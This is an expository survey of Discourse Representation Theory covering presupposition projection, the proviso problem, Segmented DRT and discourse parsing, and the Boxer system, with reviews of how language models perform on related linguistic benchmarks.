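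When a presupposition survives inside a larger sentence, linguists say that it projects. Most do, but there are exceptions, as a pair of examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on DRT shows:

- If Pedro is a mean farmer, he beats his donkey.
- If Pedro has a donkey, he beats his donkey.

The sentence about the mean farmer normally commits the speaker to the claim that Pedro has a donkey. The second sentence doesn't, although it contains the same trigger in the same place. The projection problem is to predict when a whole sentence keeps the presuppositions of its parts. In 1979 Gerald Gazdar proposed that hearers add presuppositions last and drop any that clash with what they have already concluded. In the second sentence, "If Pedro has a donkey" suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether he has one, so hearers drop the presupposition. Gazdar's proposal works for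 both sentences, but it doesn't explain why presuppositions should come last.

### Binding and accommodation

In DRT, presuppositions are a kind of anaphora. *Presupposition Projection as Anaphora Resolution* (van der Sandt, 1992) argues that "his donkey" differs from "it" only in having more descriptive content. In "If Pedro has a donkey, he beats it", the pronoun picks up the donkey in the if-clause, and nobody concludes that there is a donkey. "His donkey" can pick up the same antecedent.

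Presuppositions carry more descriptive content than pronouns, which matters when there is no antecedent. If a speaker mentions "Pedro's sister" to someone who didn't know that Pedro had a sister, the hearer will normally add her to the DRS, a process called accommodation. The pronoun "she" alone gives the hearer too little information to do this.

In van der Sandt's procedure, the hearer first builds a DRS in which each presupposition has a box of its own, marked here with the symbol ∂. The hearer then deals with the marked boxes as follows:

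1. Look for a suitable referent in the accessible boxes.
2. If there is one, bind the presupposition to it by equating the two referents.
3. If there is none, accommodate the presupposition by adding its referent and conditions to an accessible box. Try the outermost box first, and move inward only if the result is unacceptable, for example because it is contradictory.

With "he" and "his" already resolved to Pedro, "If Pedro has a donkey, he beats his donkey" starts out as

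[x : Pedro(x), [y : donkey(y), has(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, z), ∂[z : donkey(z), has(x, z)]]].

The left box is accessible to the right one, and it contains y, a donkey that Pedro has. Binding z to y gives

[x : Pedro(x), [y : donkey(y), has(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y)]],

which has the same form as the DRS for "If Pedro owns a donkey, he beats it". It can be true even if Pedro has no donkey, so nothing has projected.

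"If Pedro is a mean farmer, he beats his donkey" starts out as

[x : Pedro(x), [ : mean-farmer(x)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, z), ∂[z : donkey(z), has(x, z)]]].

The only accessible referent is x, and Pedro isn't a donkey. The hearer therefore accommodates, starting with the outermost box:

[x, z : Pedro(x), donkey(z), has(x, z), [ : mean-farmer(x)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, z)]].

This can't be true unless Pedro has a donkey. Accommodation in the left box would produce "If Pedro is a mean farmer and has a donkey, he beats it", and in the right box "If Pedro is a mean farmer, he has a donkey and beats it". People don't normally understand the sentence in either way.

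A sentence with several triggers can involve both operations. In "If Fred is protesting, then his son is protesting, too", the hearer accommodates Fred's son in the outermost box. "Too" presupposes that someone other than the son is protesting, and Fred in the if-clause can serve as that person. So the sentence conveys that Fred has a son but not that anyone is protesting. Because one mechanism covers pronouns and presuppositions, it is fairly easy to program. Blackburn and Bos implement it in *Working with Discourse Representation Theory* by extending a program for resolving pronouns.

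The theory relies heavily on the preference for the outermost box, but nobody has a good explanation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments on processing speed support the preference, but calls the lack of an explanation "somewhat embarrassing". One proposal is that hearers prefer whichever interpretation makes the stronger claim, but it is doubtful that they do so in general. An apparent exception to the preference is "Most Germans wash their cars on Saturday", which seems to be about Germans who own cars. This looks like accommodation in a middle position. Van der Sandt's explanation is that "their" depends on "most Germans", so the presupposition about cars can't move outside the scope of that phrase.

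The word "too" is a problem for the idea that descriptive content makes accommodation possible. "Wilma is pregnant, too" presupposes that someone else is pregnant, which is plenty of descriptive content, but the sentence sounds very odd if nobody else is under discussion.

Bradley (2025), in *Presupposition Projection as Anaphora Resolution*, a teaching handout named after van der Sandt's paper, describes a problem with sentences like "Either there is no bathroom here, or the bathroom is somewhere strange". The bathroom in the first half is inaccessible, so "the bathroom" cannot be bound to it. Accommodating the presupposition in the outermost box would contradict the first half, so it has to be accommodated in the second half, which then means that there is a bathroom and it is in a strange place. The sentence would then be true of a house with one bathroom in a strange place and another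 in an ordinary one, though intuitively it is false. Double Negation DRT avoids the problem by making the first bathroom accessible.

### The satisfaction theory and Theo's wife

The main rival theory leaves presuppositions where they are and changes the context in which the hearer checks them. Lauri Karttunen argued in 1974 that a presupposition inside a larger sentence need not hold in the conversation's actual context, as long as it holds in "a certain local extension of it" (quoted in Simons 2022, *On Heim's "On the Projection Problem for Presuppositions"*). For the second half of a conditional, that extension is the actual context plus the if-clause.

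Irene Heim made this precise in 1983. Leaving out discourse referents, the hearer's information is a set C of possible worlds. Updating C with a sentence keeps the worlds in which it is true, and the update is undefined unless the sentence's presuppositions hold in every world in C. For conditionals,

C + (if A, B) = C − ((C + A) − ((C + A) + B)).

The hearer temporarily assumes A, finds the remaining worlds in which B is false, and removes those worlds from C. B applies only to worlds in which A is true, so its presupposition p has to hold only in those. The sentence as a whole therefore presupposes only "if A, p".

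This theory also handles "If Pedro has a donkey, he beats his donkey". It predicts the presupposition that if Pedro has a donkey, he has a donkey, which is true whether or not he has one. For the sentence about the mean farmer, it predicts the presupposition that if Pedro is a mean farmer, he has a donkey. Suppose the hearer starts with five possible worlds and accommodates whatever each theory requires.

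| World | Is Pedro a mean farmer? | Does he have a donkey? | Does he beat it? | Satisfaction theory | Binding theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | yes | keeps | keeps |
| w₂ | yes | yes | no | removes | removes |
| w₃ | yes | no | – | removes | removes |
| w₄ | no | yes | no | keeps | keeps |
| w₅ | no | no | – | keeps | removes |

The only disagreement is over w₅, where Pedro is not mean and has no donkey. People seem to remove it, because they conclude that he has a donkey whether he is mean or not.

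"If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conveys that Theo has a wife. The satisfaction theory predicts only that he has one if he hates sonnets. Bart Geurts named this mismatch the proviso problem in 1996. DRT predicts the unconditional reading directly. The if-clause mentions no wife for "his wife" to bind to, so the presupposition goes in the outermost box.

Defenders of the satisfaction theory reply that hearers strengthen the presupposition. It would be strange for a speaker to assume a connection between sonnets and marriage, so the hearer concludes that the speaker is assuming that Theo is married. Sentences where a connection is plausible provide some evidence for this. "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" suggests only that he has a wetsuit if he is a diver, whereas "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wetsuit" suggests that he has one whatever his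 mood.

But plausibility can't be the whole explanation. Under the satisfaction theory, "Peter knows that if the problem was easy, someone solved it" and "If the problem was easy, then it was Kristie who solved it" both presuppose that if the problem was easy, someone solved it. Only the second suggests that someone did solve it. One reply is that "it was Kristie who" implies that people are already discussing who solved the problem, but that doesn't explain the example about Theo's generous mood, which has nothing similar.

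DRT has the opposite problem with the scuba diver example. "Theo is a scuba diver" introduces no wetsuit, so DRT predicts that the hearer will add one to the outermost box and conclude that Theo has a wetsuit. Accommodating the wetsuit in the right-hand box would give a better result, "If Theo is a scuba diver, he has a wetsuit and will bring it", but the preference for the outermost box rules this out.

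The knowledge that divers tend to have wetsuits seems to be missing. Krahmer and Piwek (1997), in *Presupposition projection as proof construction*, object that van der Sandt gives no formal account of how such knowledge affects presuppositions. To fix this, they combine his approach with a deductive system in which proofs are objects that presuppositions can pick up. This could also help with "If John buys a car, he checks the motor first", where the hearer has to infer the motor from the car.

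However, allowing too much inference would remove one of DRT's advantages over the satisfaction theory. Bradley gives the example "If John has grandchildren, his children will be happy", which seems to convey that John has children. The satisfaction theory predicts no presupposition, because having grandchildren entails having children. In van der Sandt's theory, grandchildren are not a suitable antecedent for "his children", so accommodation leads to the conclusion that John has children. If hearers could always infer a missing antecedent, binding would succeed here and DRT would no longer predict that conclusion.

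### Four small language models and Theo's wife

Work on language models and the proviso problem began with the CONFER dataset. In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write 3,600 conditionals from templates designed by linguists, then turned these into 18,000 pairs for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether each conditional entails the presupposition of its second half. The if-clause ranges from equivalent to the presupposition, as in "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party", to unrelated to it, as in "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport". When the if-clause is unrelated, the correct label is entailment.

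GPT-4o did best of the four language models that Azin and colleagues prompted, with 64% correct when it received no examples. It was weakest where the if-clause and the presupposition were unrelated, giving the expected label for 54% of the pairs with possessives and 35% of the pairs with "again".

In the follow-up, *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (March 2026), Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues built a dataset called PROVISER. They took 900 CONFER pairs labelled "entailment" and expanded them to about 8,500 by altering the sentences. They also gave every pair a theory-based label, which was always "neutral" because the satisfaction theory predicts only a conditional presupposition. They tested four small language models: RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already been trained on natural language inference, and the general-purpose Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

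Before any further training, RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human label on all the original pairs and the theory-based label on none. Azin and colleagues conclude that the models' answers fit people's judgments rather than the theories' predictions. The result is weaker than it sounds, because all 900 original pairs have the same human label, so a program that always printed "entailment" would also score 100% against that label and 0% against the theory-based one. The theory-based label also represents only the satisfaction theory, without any strengthening, whereas Van der Sandt's theory would label almost all the original pairs "entailment".

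The human labels are also questionable. They come from annotation rather than an experiment with ordinary readers, and only one annotator checked the altered pairs. PROVISER labels "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" as entailing that John has a wetsuit, although this is the standard example of a sentence that people take to mean only that he has one if he is a scuba diver.

The altered sentences are more informative because some of them change the correct answer. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his garment" doesn't entail that Matt has a wetsuit, and "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" doesn't entail that Nadia has watched Star Wars. Without further training, the language models correctly labeled only 24–52% of such pairs "neutral".

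Azin and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on CONFER and tested them again. On altered sentences with "again", all four scored below 4%. On possessives with a related if-clause, RoBERTa reached 22% and the others stayed below 15%. The exception was Llama, which exceeded 80% on possessives with an unrelated if-clause. A reader can tell that Titanic is not Star Wars without a theory of projection, so these mistakes suggest that the models often gave the answer that usually goes with this kind of sentence.

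Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison with people. CONFER's labels come from human annotators, so a model's agreement with similar labels after fine-tuning partly shows that the training worked. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on sentences with "again" in which the researchers had changed only irrelevant context. Three of the language models fell below 15% and Llama fell to 47%, though all except Gemma had scored above 80% before fine-tuning. The models had probably learned to associate "again" after a related if-clause with the label "neutral", which is correct for many such sentences in CONFER.

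To see which words affected the answers, Azin and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It moves step by step from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and adds up how sensitive the network's output F is to each token i along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

They divided the score of the trigger words by the average for all words. On sentences with altered structure, such as "either … or" instead of "if", the fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa were both 99–100% accurate. But RoBERTa's ratio was between 11 and 17, while DeBERTa's was below 1, so the trigger words influenced DeBERTa less than an average word did. Models can evidently reach the same accuracy while using the text very differently.

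When Azin and colleagues replaced the trigger phrase with an unsuitable one, the ratios did not change significantly. They take this to mean that the language models rely on the trigger's position, not its meaning. The wrong answers about Titanic are better evidence for that, because the lack of a significant change doesn't show that the ratios stayed the same.

### People and language models rate the same sentences

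A study from May 2026 did ask ordinary readers. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, wrote 90 conditionals about 30 things a person might have, each with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant if-clause. For the wetsuit, these were:

- If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit.
- If Tim likes swimming, he will pack his wetsuit.
- If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit.

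After reading each sentence, 120 people rated from 0 to 7 how likely it was that the person in the sentence had the thing in question. Half of them also saw a line of background, such as "Jack is from Ottawa". Four language models received the same task and had to reason step by step before giving a rating.

If hearers always accommodate in the outermost box, the three ratings should be about equally high. If they strengthen a conditional presupposition when the if-clause is irrelevant, Sara's wetsuit should get the highest rating. The table shows the average ratings without background. The figures for people are sums of the coefficients from Azin and colleagues' regression.

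| | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

People gave their lowest ratings after irrelevant if-clauses, contrary to both predictions. Ratings fell only from 5.3 to 5.0 for things that most people have, such as a smartphone, but from 5.0 to 3.9 for less common things, such as a wetsuit.

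People may still have accommodated the presupposition. In a preliminary study, 30 other people rated how likely a random person with some irrelevant characteristic was to have the thing, and the average was only 2.8. An "if" sentence containing "her wetsuit" apparently raises that considerably. With a relevant characteristic, the average was already 5.5, so the sentence added little. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people and different questions, but it fits the idea that hearers treat a presupposition as evidence to weigh against their existing beliefs, rather than simply adding it to a DRS as a fact.

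GPT-5 and Gemini gave their highest ratings after irrelevant if-clauses, as the idea of strengthening predicts. GPT-5 rated both Jack's and Sara's wetsuits at 6, citing the possessive and general knowledge about ownership. Azin and colleagues see this as reliance on the wording, because GPT-5 did not take into account whether being a diver makes owning a wetsuit more likely. Under van der Sandt's theory, though, GPT-5 interpreted both sentences correctly.

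Azin and colleagues measured agreement with people by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Qwen had the highest correlations, 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. GPT-5 showed no significant correlation in either case. Even Qwen's correlations are low, so it was "most human-like" only in comparison with the other models.

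The researchers also had another language model, Claude Haiku, assess the models' stated reasoning with a checklist of 52 yes-or-no questions, or 59 when there was background. The checklist covers, for example, whether the explanation correctly identifies the trigger and whether the rating fits the reasoning. With background, GPT-5 satisfied 63% of the checklist and Gemini 61%, against 41% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. Qwen's explanations therefore scored worst, although its ratings correlated best with people's. Azin and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may imitate the pattern of human answers without reasoning about presuppositions, but they also allow that the larger ones may just be better at writing explanations.

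The checklist has limitations. Two PhD students in linguistics checked 5% of the judged outputs. They agreed with each other on 89% of the questions but with Claude Haiku on only 79%. The gap of more than 20 points between the larger and smaller models could be real despite that much error, but the 2-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is too small to be meaningful. The checklist is also based on the principles of satisfaction theory, so an explanation that follows van der Sandt could lose marks. In addition, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models tested, helped write the questions.

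### "Also" in Japanese

The experiments so far used English and mostly possessives. In Japanese, the particle *mo* means "also", and *Taro-mo ki-ta*, "Taro also came", presupposes that someone other than Taro came. The presupposition survives in "Taro might have come too". *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, November 2026) presents an inference dataset built from sentences with such particles. Three native speakers without training in linguistics judged a sample, and the researchers discarded groups of sentences where the majority disagreed with the intended label.

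GPT-5.2 got 85.1% of the whole dataset right but only 41.5% of the 1,057 items that depend on a presupposition. It got 47.0% of the items with *mo* right and 28.3% of those with *sae* ("even"), though linguists disagree about whether *sae* has this presupposition.

One possible explanation is that the task encourages strict logic. A smaller Japanese language model, LLM-jp-4-8B-Thinking, reasoned that "Even Taro submitted a report" doesn't specify whether others submitted one. That is defensible as an account of what the sentence explicitly asserts. But Mikami and Yanaka also tried plain questions, such as asking after "Taro also submitted a report" whether anyone other than Taro had submitted one. GPT-5.2 gave the expected "yes" for only 8.9% of 45 such items, while the older Llama-3.1-70B gave it for 84.4%.

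Adding a solved example to the prompt helped in some cases. When the example had the same inference as the new item but different words, the accuracy of Swallow-3.1-70B, a version of Llama with extra training on Japanese, rose from 70.3% to 97.6% on the whole dataset. This implies that it got at least 87% of the presupposition items right, compared with 25.7% before. However, the example always had the same answer as the new item, so copying the answer would have produced the same improvement. When the prompt instead contained one example of each answer, Swallow's accuracy was only 81.5%.

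The *mo* items also require a kind of accommodation that van der Sandt's theory has trouble explaining even in people. They present "Taro also came" with no earlier mention of anyone else, much like "Wilma is pregnant, too" out of the blue, so the hearer has nothing to bind the presupposition to and has to accommodate another person who came. The native speakers evidently did so when asked to judge the inference. GPT-5.2 mostly did not, whereas GPT-5 had readily inferred that Sara had a wetsuit.

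## Segmented DRT and how sentences connect

DRT narrows down the possible antecedents of a pronoun, but it often leaves more than one. In 1979 Jerry Hobbs compared these two texts:

- John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination.
- John can open Bill's safe. He'll have to change the combination soon.

Readers take "he" to be John when he knows the combination, and Bill when he has to change it. Basic DRT can't explain the difference, because both men have referents in the outermost box and "he" could refer to either. The difference comes from how the sentences connect. Knowing the combination enables John to open the safe. Having to change it is a consequence of John's being able to open it, which is a problem for Bill, who owns the safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbs argued that hearers look for the most coherent interpretation of the whole text, and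 that this often decides a pronoun's antecedent. They look for coherence even when the text gives them little help. After "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach", readers may start to wonder whether Turkish spinach is especially good.

The DRT described so far cannot record such connections. It adds each new sentence's referents and conditions to the existing ones without recording their order. So "John ate. He danced" and "John danced. He ate" produce the same DRS, though a hearer would take the events to have happened in a different order.

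### Segments and relations

Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides extended DRT to deal with this. In their Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), each segment of a text, usually a clause, has its own DRS with a label such as π₁. Discourse relations connect the labels. A group of connected segments can also have a label and enter into relations as a unit.

| Relation | What the later segment does | Example | Type |
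|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | reports what happened next | Pedro bought a donkey. He rode it home. | coordinating |
| Result | gives an effect | Pedro's donkey went lame. He walked home. | coordinating |
| Elaboration | gives more detail | Pedro had a good day. He bought a donkey. | subordinating |
| Explanation | gives a cause | Pedro walked home. His donkey was lame. | subordinating |

A coordinating relation puts a new segment on the same level as the earlier one, while a subordinating relation puts it a level below, where it supports the earlier segment.

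These relations affect truth conditions. To state the clause for Narration, SDRT needs event referents, which are discourse referents for the events that verbs describe. "A farmer bought a donkey. He rode it home" then becomes

π₁ : [e₁, x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), bought(e₁, x, y)]
π₂ : [e₂ : rode-home(e₂, x, y)]
Narration(π₁, π₂).

Let K₁ and K₂ be the DRSs with the labels π₁ and π₂. An embedding f verifies Narration(π₁, π₂) if and only if

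- some g with f[K₁]g verifies K₁,
- some h with g[K₂]h verifies K₂, and
- h(e₁) ⊃⊂ h(e₂), which means that the story moves forward in time from the one event to the other.

Since h extends g, "he" and "it" can refer to the farmer and the donkey. Suppose the farmer rode the donkey home on Monday and bought it on Tuesday. Both DRSs and their merge are true, but the text is false as a narration because the events are in the wrong order.

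### The right frontier

Relations also restrict pronouns. Asher and Lascarides illustrate this with a text about John's evening:

| Segment | Sentence | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | John had a great evening last night. | – |
| π₂ | He had a great meal. | elaborates on π₁ |
| π₃ | He ate salmon. | elaborates on π₂ |
| π₄ | He devoured lots of cheese. | continues from π₃ |
| π₅ | He won a dancing competition. | continues from π₂ |

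In a diagram, subordinating relations point down and coordinating relations point right:

```
π₁ great evening
│
│ Elaboration
▼
π₂ great meal ───Narration──▶ π₅ dancing competition
│
│ Elaboration
▼
π₃ salmon ───Narration──▶ π₄ cheese
```

Suppose the speaker now adds, "It was a beautiful pink." Hearers can't easily take "it" to be the salmon. Basic DRT predicts that they can, because no negation or conditional makes the salmon's referent inaccessible. SDRT rules this reading out with the Right Frontier Constraint. A new segment can attach only to the right frontier, which consists of the latest segment and any segments that dominate it, and its pronouns must have their antecedents there. After the dancing competition, the right frontier consists of π₅ and π₁, but the salmon is in π₃.

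Distance alone doesn't explain the problem, because "He hadn't enjoyed himself so much in years" could come next and attach to π₁, the most distant segment. The remark about the colour would have been fine directly after "He ate salmon", when π₃ was still on the right frontier.

### Inferring a relation by default

Few texts spell out the relations between their sentences with words such as "then" or "because", so the reader has to infer them. SDRT models this inference with defaults, which are rules that normally hold but can be overridden by better information. Lascarides and Asher's best-known example, from 1993, is "Max fell. John pushed him." Most people conclude that the push came first, although the text mentions it last.

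If A > B means "if A, then normally B", the main rules for a segment β that attaches to an earlier segment α are:

1. β attaches to α > Narration(α, β).
2. β attaches to α, α reports that someone fell, and β reports that someone pushed them > the push caused the fall.
3. β attaches to α, and the event in β caused the event in α > Explanation(α, β).

Two further rules have no exceptions: events in a Narration happen in the order of the text, and a cause doesn't come after its effect. Rules 1 and 2 conflict, since Narration would put the fall before the push. Rule 2 takes precedence because it is more specific, just as "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Rule 3 then gives Explanation. Only rule 1 applies to "Max stood up. John greeted him", so the result is Narration. If two defaults conflict and neither is more specific, neither conclusion follows.

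When we infer how sentences connect, adding premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Suppose Max and John are at the edge of a cliff and John hits Max on the neck. Max falls, John pushes him, and Max rolls over the edge. Now the blow explains the fall, and the push comes after the fall. The sentences about the fall and the push, which suggested Explanation on their own, are now part of a Narration.

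Rule 2 also shows how much work this approach requires. Someone has to write down what pushing does to people, what owners do about safes that other people can open, and so on. The same problem kept SHRDLU in its world of blocks. For practical uses, researchers have mostly turned to parsers trained on texts in which people have marked the relations.

### Three collections of conversations

In *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, Asher, Hunter and colleagues describe one such collection, STAC. It contains 1,081 dialogues from an online version of the board game The Settlers of Catan, in which players trade goods such as wheat and sheep. In one dialogue, a player offers a sheep for wheat, three others decline, and the player answers all three with a single "kk". That reply attaches to three earlier segments, so the structure can't be a tree. In another, a player steals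 a resource and then offers to give "it" back for some ore. Nobody has mentioned the resource in the chat, so the antecedent of "it" comes from the theft, which appears only in the game's log.

Four people without special knowledge of linguistics annotated the dialogues, after training on 22 others. Asher and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for which segments are connected but only 0.58 for the relations between them. Experts then revised the annotations in at least five stages. The finished structures obey a version of the Right Frontier Constraint, adapted for conversations with several speakers, 95% of the time. This supports the constraint, though people working within SDRT drew the structures.

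*Molweni* (2020) presents a larger collection, made up of chats about problems with the Ubuntu operating system. *DADgraph* (2021) reports that the collection has 10,000 dialogues and leaves out those with sentences of more than 20 words. The Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus records pairs of players in the video game Minecraft. In each pair, an "architect" gives instructions and a "builder" places the blocks. The builder's actions also count as segments.

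A parser receives text that is already divided into segments, and it has to find the links and name the relations. It leaves the words inside each segment as they are, unlike the parsers that output DRSs, so it gives no pronoun an antecedent. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the parser's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct answers that it finds):

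F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the annotators marked four links and a parser proposes five, of which three are correct. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and the link score is 0.67. If only two of those three also have the right relation, the score for the full structure is 0.44.

### Building the graph one turn at a time

In *Llamipa*, Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 to build these graphs incrementally. For each new turn in a conversation, Llamipa receives up to 15 earlier segments and the relations it has already predicted among them. It outputs the new relations, for example that segment 1 is a Result of segment 0, and these become part of the input for the next turn. As in DRT, the interpretation of each new turn depends on a representation of the earlier context.

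On the Minecraft corpus, Llamipa scored 0.88 for links and 0.80 for the full structure, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for BERTLine, an earlier parser that looks at one pair of segments at a time. On STAC, Llamipa scored 0.86 and 0.78 when its input included the game events, but 0.78 and 0.61 on the chat-only version. People had also found the chat-only version harder to annotate, because they didn't know what was happening in the game.

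Llamipa uses the graph it has built. In cases where it had correctly linked an answer to a question, Thompson and colleagues deleted the relations that marked the question as a question, and the F1 for such answers fell from 0.87 to 0.37. When they deleted all earlier relations, the score for the full structure fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The second drop makes the graph look more important than it is, because Llamipa was trained with one. A version of Llama 3 that the researchers trained on isolated pairs of segments, without a graph, scored 0.73.

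In October 2026, Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues did the opposite experiment in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*. They kept the annotators' relations but replaced the words of all earlier segments with a placeholder. The score of an English version of Llamipa fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. The relations reflect some of what the annotators understood from the words, so the parser was partly relying on human interpretation. Still, a parser that labels a conversation this well without reading most of it has learned a lot about how Minecraft dialogues are typically structured, so its high scores are weak evidence that it understands them.

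Some relations depend on a single word. Tomisaki and colleagues had translated the corpus into Japanese, where *demo* means "but". When they removed *demo*, a Japanese version of Llamipa fell from 0.73 to 0.11 F1 on the relation Contrast.

### Prompting instead of training

A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task from instructions alone. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) tested several models that reason before answering and had them build the graph turn by turn, as Llamipa does. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two of these models and for the best fine-tuned parser on each collection.

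| System | STAC: link | STAC: full | Molweni: link | Molweni: full | Minecraft: link | Minecraft: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 66.0 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 30.2 | 66.4 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 38.7 | 56.7 | 22.3 | 69.6 | 34.2 |
| Best fine-tuned parser | 77.5 | 60.7 | 83.4 | 60.0 | 88.3 | 79.5 |

The prompted systems did better than ChatGPT had in earlier studies, where its best full score on STAC was 25.3. But their link scores on STAC were only about eight points above the 58.4 that Asher and colleagues calculated for simply attaching every segment to the one before it.

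Relations were the bigger problem. In a separate task, Li and Carenini gave systems two connected segments and asked only for the relation between them. On texts annotated according to SDRT, GPT-5-mini got 37.9% right, against 83.0% for the best fine-tuned system, which had fewer than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Across all the theories in the benchmark, GPT-5-mini overused "elaboration", the most common label, and had trouble telling "causal" from "explanation".

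Tomisaki and colleagues obtained much better results from a newer language model, GPT-5.5, by showing it complete annotated dialogues. On the Japanese Minecraft corpus, its average F1 over all relations, weighted by their frequency, was 0.41 with no examples, 0.60 with one dialogue and 0.72 with four. Llamipa scored 0.79 after training on 288 dialogues. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved far less with examples, from 0.24 to 0.33.

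Examples don't always help much. In *Worth Their Weights?* (October 2026), Gessler and Zeldes tested parsers for Rhetorical Structure Theory, which arranges each text in a tree. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) solved examples and a list of relations, and it scored 28.2 for the full structure of newspaper articles. A fine-tuned parser based on a network with 150 million parameters scored 48.6, and the best fine-tuned parser scored 55.1. DeepSeek's output was malformed for 9 of the 38 articles, which each scored zero. Formatting doesn't fully explain the low score, because another large language model, Qwen 3.5, scored 24.0 when Gessler and Zeldes forced it to produce only well-formed trees.

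### What a low score measures

None of these studies tested people under the same conditions as the language models. Li and Carenini use agreement between annotators as a substitute, but a kappa of 0.58 can't be compared directly with an F1 of 38.8 or 60.7. The kappa does show that even trained people often disagree about relations. To get a perfect score, a model would have to reproduce the experts' final choices, even where other trained people had chosen differently.

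The annotators had also practised on 560 turns of conversation. The prompt that Li and Carenini used for building graphs only named the relations, without defining them, and the names can be misleading. In one Minecraft dialogue, the architect announces that they will make a pair of horseshoes and later tells the builder to remove a brick. The annotators linked these two segments with Narration, because in this corpus Narration connects major instructions, often across a long stretch of questions and corrections. This is a strange choice by the truth clause for Narration, since removing the brick is part of making the horseshoes and doesn't come after it.

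GPT-5.5 could hardly have followed that convention without seeing examples. Its F1 for Narration was 0.00 with no examples, 0.17 with one dialogue and 0.68 with four, and this gain accounts for about a quarter of its overall improvement. Four dialogues are enough to show a system how annotators use a label, but too few to teach it to understand Japanese conversation. Even fine-tuned parsers have trouble with unfamiliar conventions. When Thompson and colleagues trained Llamipa on STAC and tested it on a cleaned version of Molweni, it scored only 0.41 for the full structure, although both collections use SDRT.

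So a low score for the full structure mostly reflects unfamiliarity with the annotation scheme, at least for the stronger language models. That is a less convincing explanation for the weak link scores, since seeing which message a reply answers takes little theory. GPT-5-mini's performance also dropped sharply once the preceding context exceeded 17 sentences.

Two other tasks in BeDiscovER depend less on a theory's vocabulary. One is to identify the order of events in news articles, which is part of what Narration and Explanation convey. GPT-5-mini could generally tell whether one event came before or after another, but it did poorly when events overlapped or one included the other. Its F1 was 43.4 on one set of articles and 36.7 on another, where the events were further apart. The best fine-tuned systems scored 70.2 and 57.9.

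The other task requires no labels. The language model receives the sentences of a text in random order and must restore the original order. DeepSeek-R1 restored 77% of a set of short everyday stories exactly, and the best fine-tuned system restored 89%. A five-sentence story has 120 possible orders, so DeepSeek-R1 must have picked up a good deal about how the sentences connect, even though it usually failed to label the relations in STAC as the annotators had.

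## Boxer and FraCaS, from text to logical proof

Parsers such as Llamipa label the connections between segments but don't analyse the words inside them. To decide what a text entails, a program has to represent those words too. Boxer, a program by the computational linguist Johan Bos, turns ordinary English text into DRSs. A larger system called Nutcracker translates the DRSs into formulas and passes them to programs that search for proofs.

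### From a pair of sentences to a proof

Nutcracker receives a text and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the first entails the second. Bos (2014), in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?*, gives this example, shortened here by a date:

- Text: Lennon was murdered by Mark David Chapman outside the Dakota.
- Hypothesis: Mark David Chapman killed Lennon.

A statistical parser first gives each word a grammatical category, which specifies what the word combines with. "Killed" needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. Boxer pairs each category with an incomplete DRS. For "killed" this is, slightly simplified,

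λy.λx.[e : kill(e), agent(e, x), patient(e, y)],

where e is the event and each λ marks a gap that another phrase has to fill. "Lennon" fills the gap for y, and "Mark David Chapman" fills the gap for x. The names also contribute referents and conditions of their own, so the hypothesis becomes

[x, y, e : Chapman(x), Lennon(y), kill(e), agent(e, x), patient(e, y)].

The DRS for the text has murder(e) instead of kill(e), and some extra conditions about the place. Chapman is the agent in both DRSs, although the text is passive and mentions Lennon first.

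Nutcracker then translates both DRSs into first-order logic, the logic of ∧, ¬, →, ∃ and ∀ in which the quantifiers range over individuals. The hypothesis becomes

∃x∃y∃e(Chapman(x) ∧ Lennon(y) ∧ kill(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ patient(e, y)).

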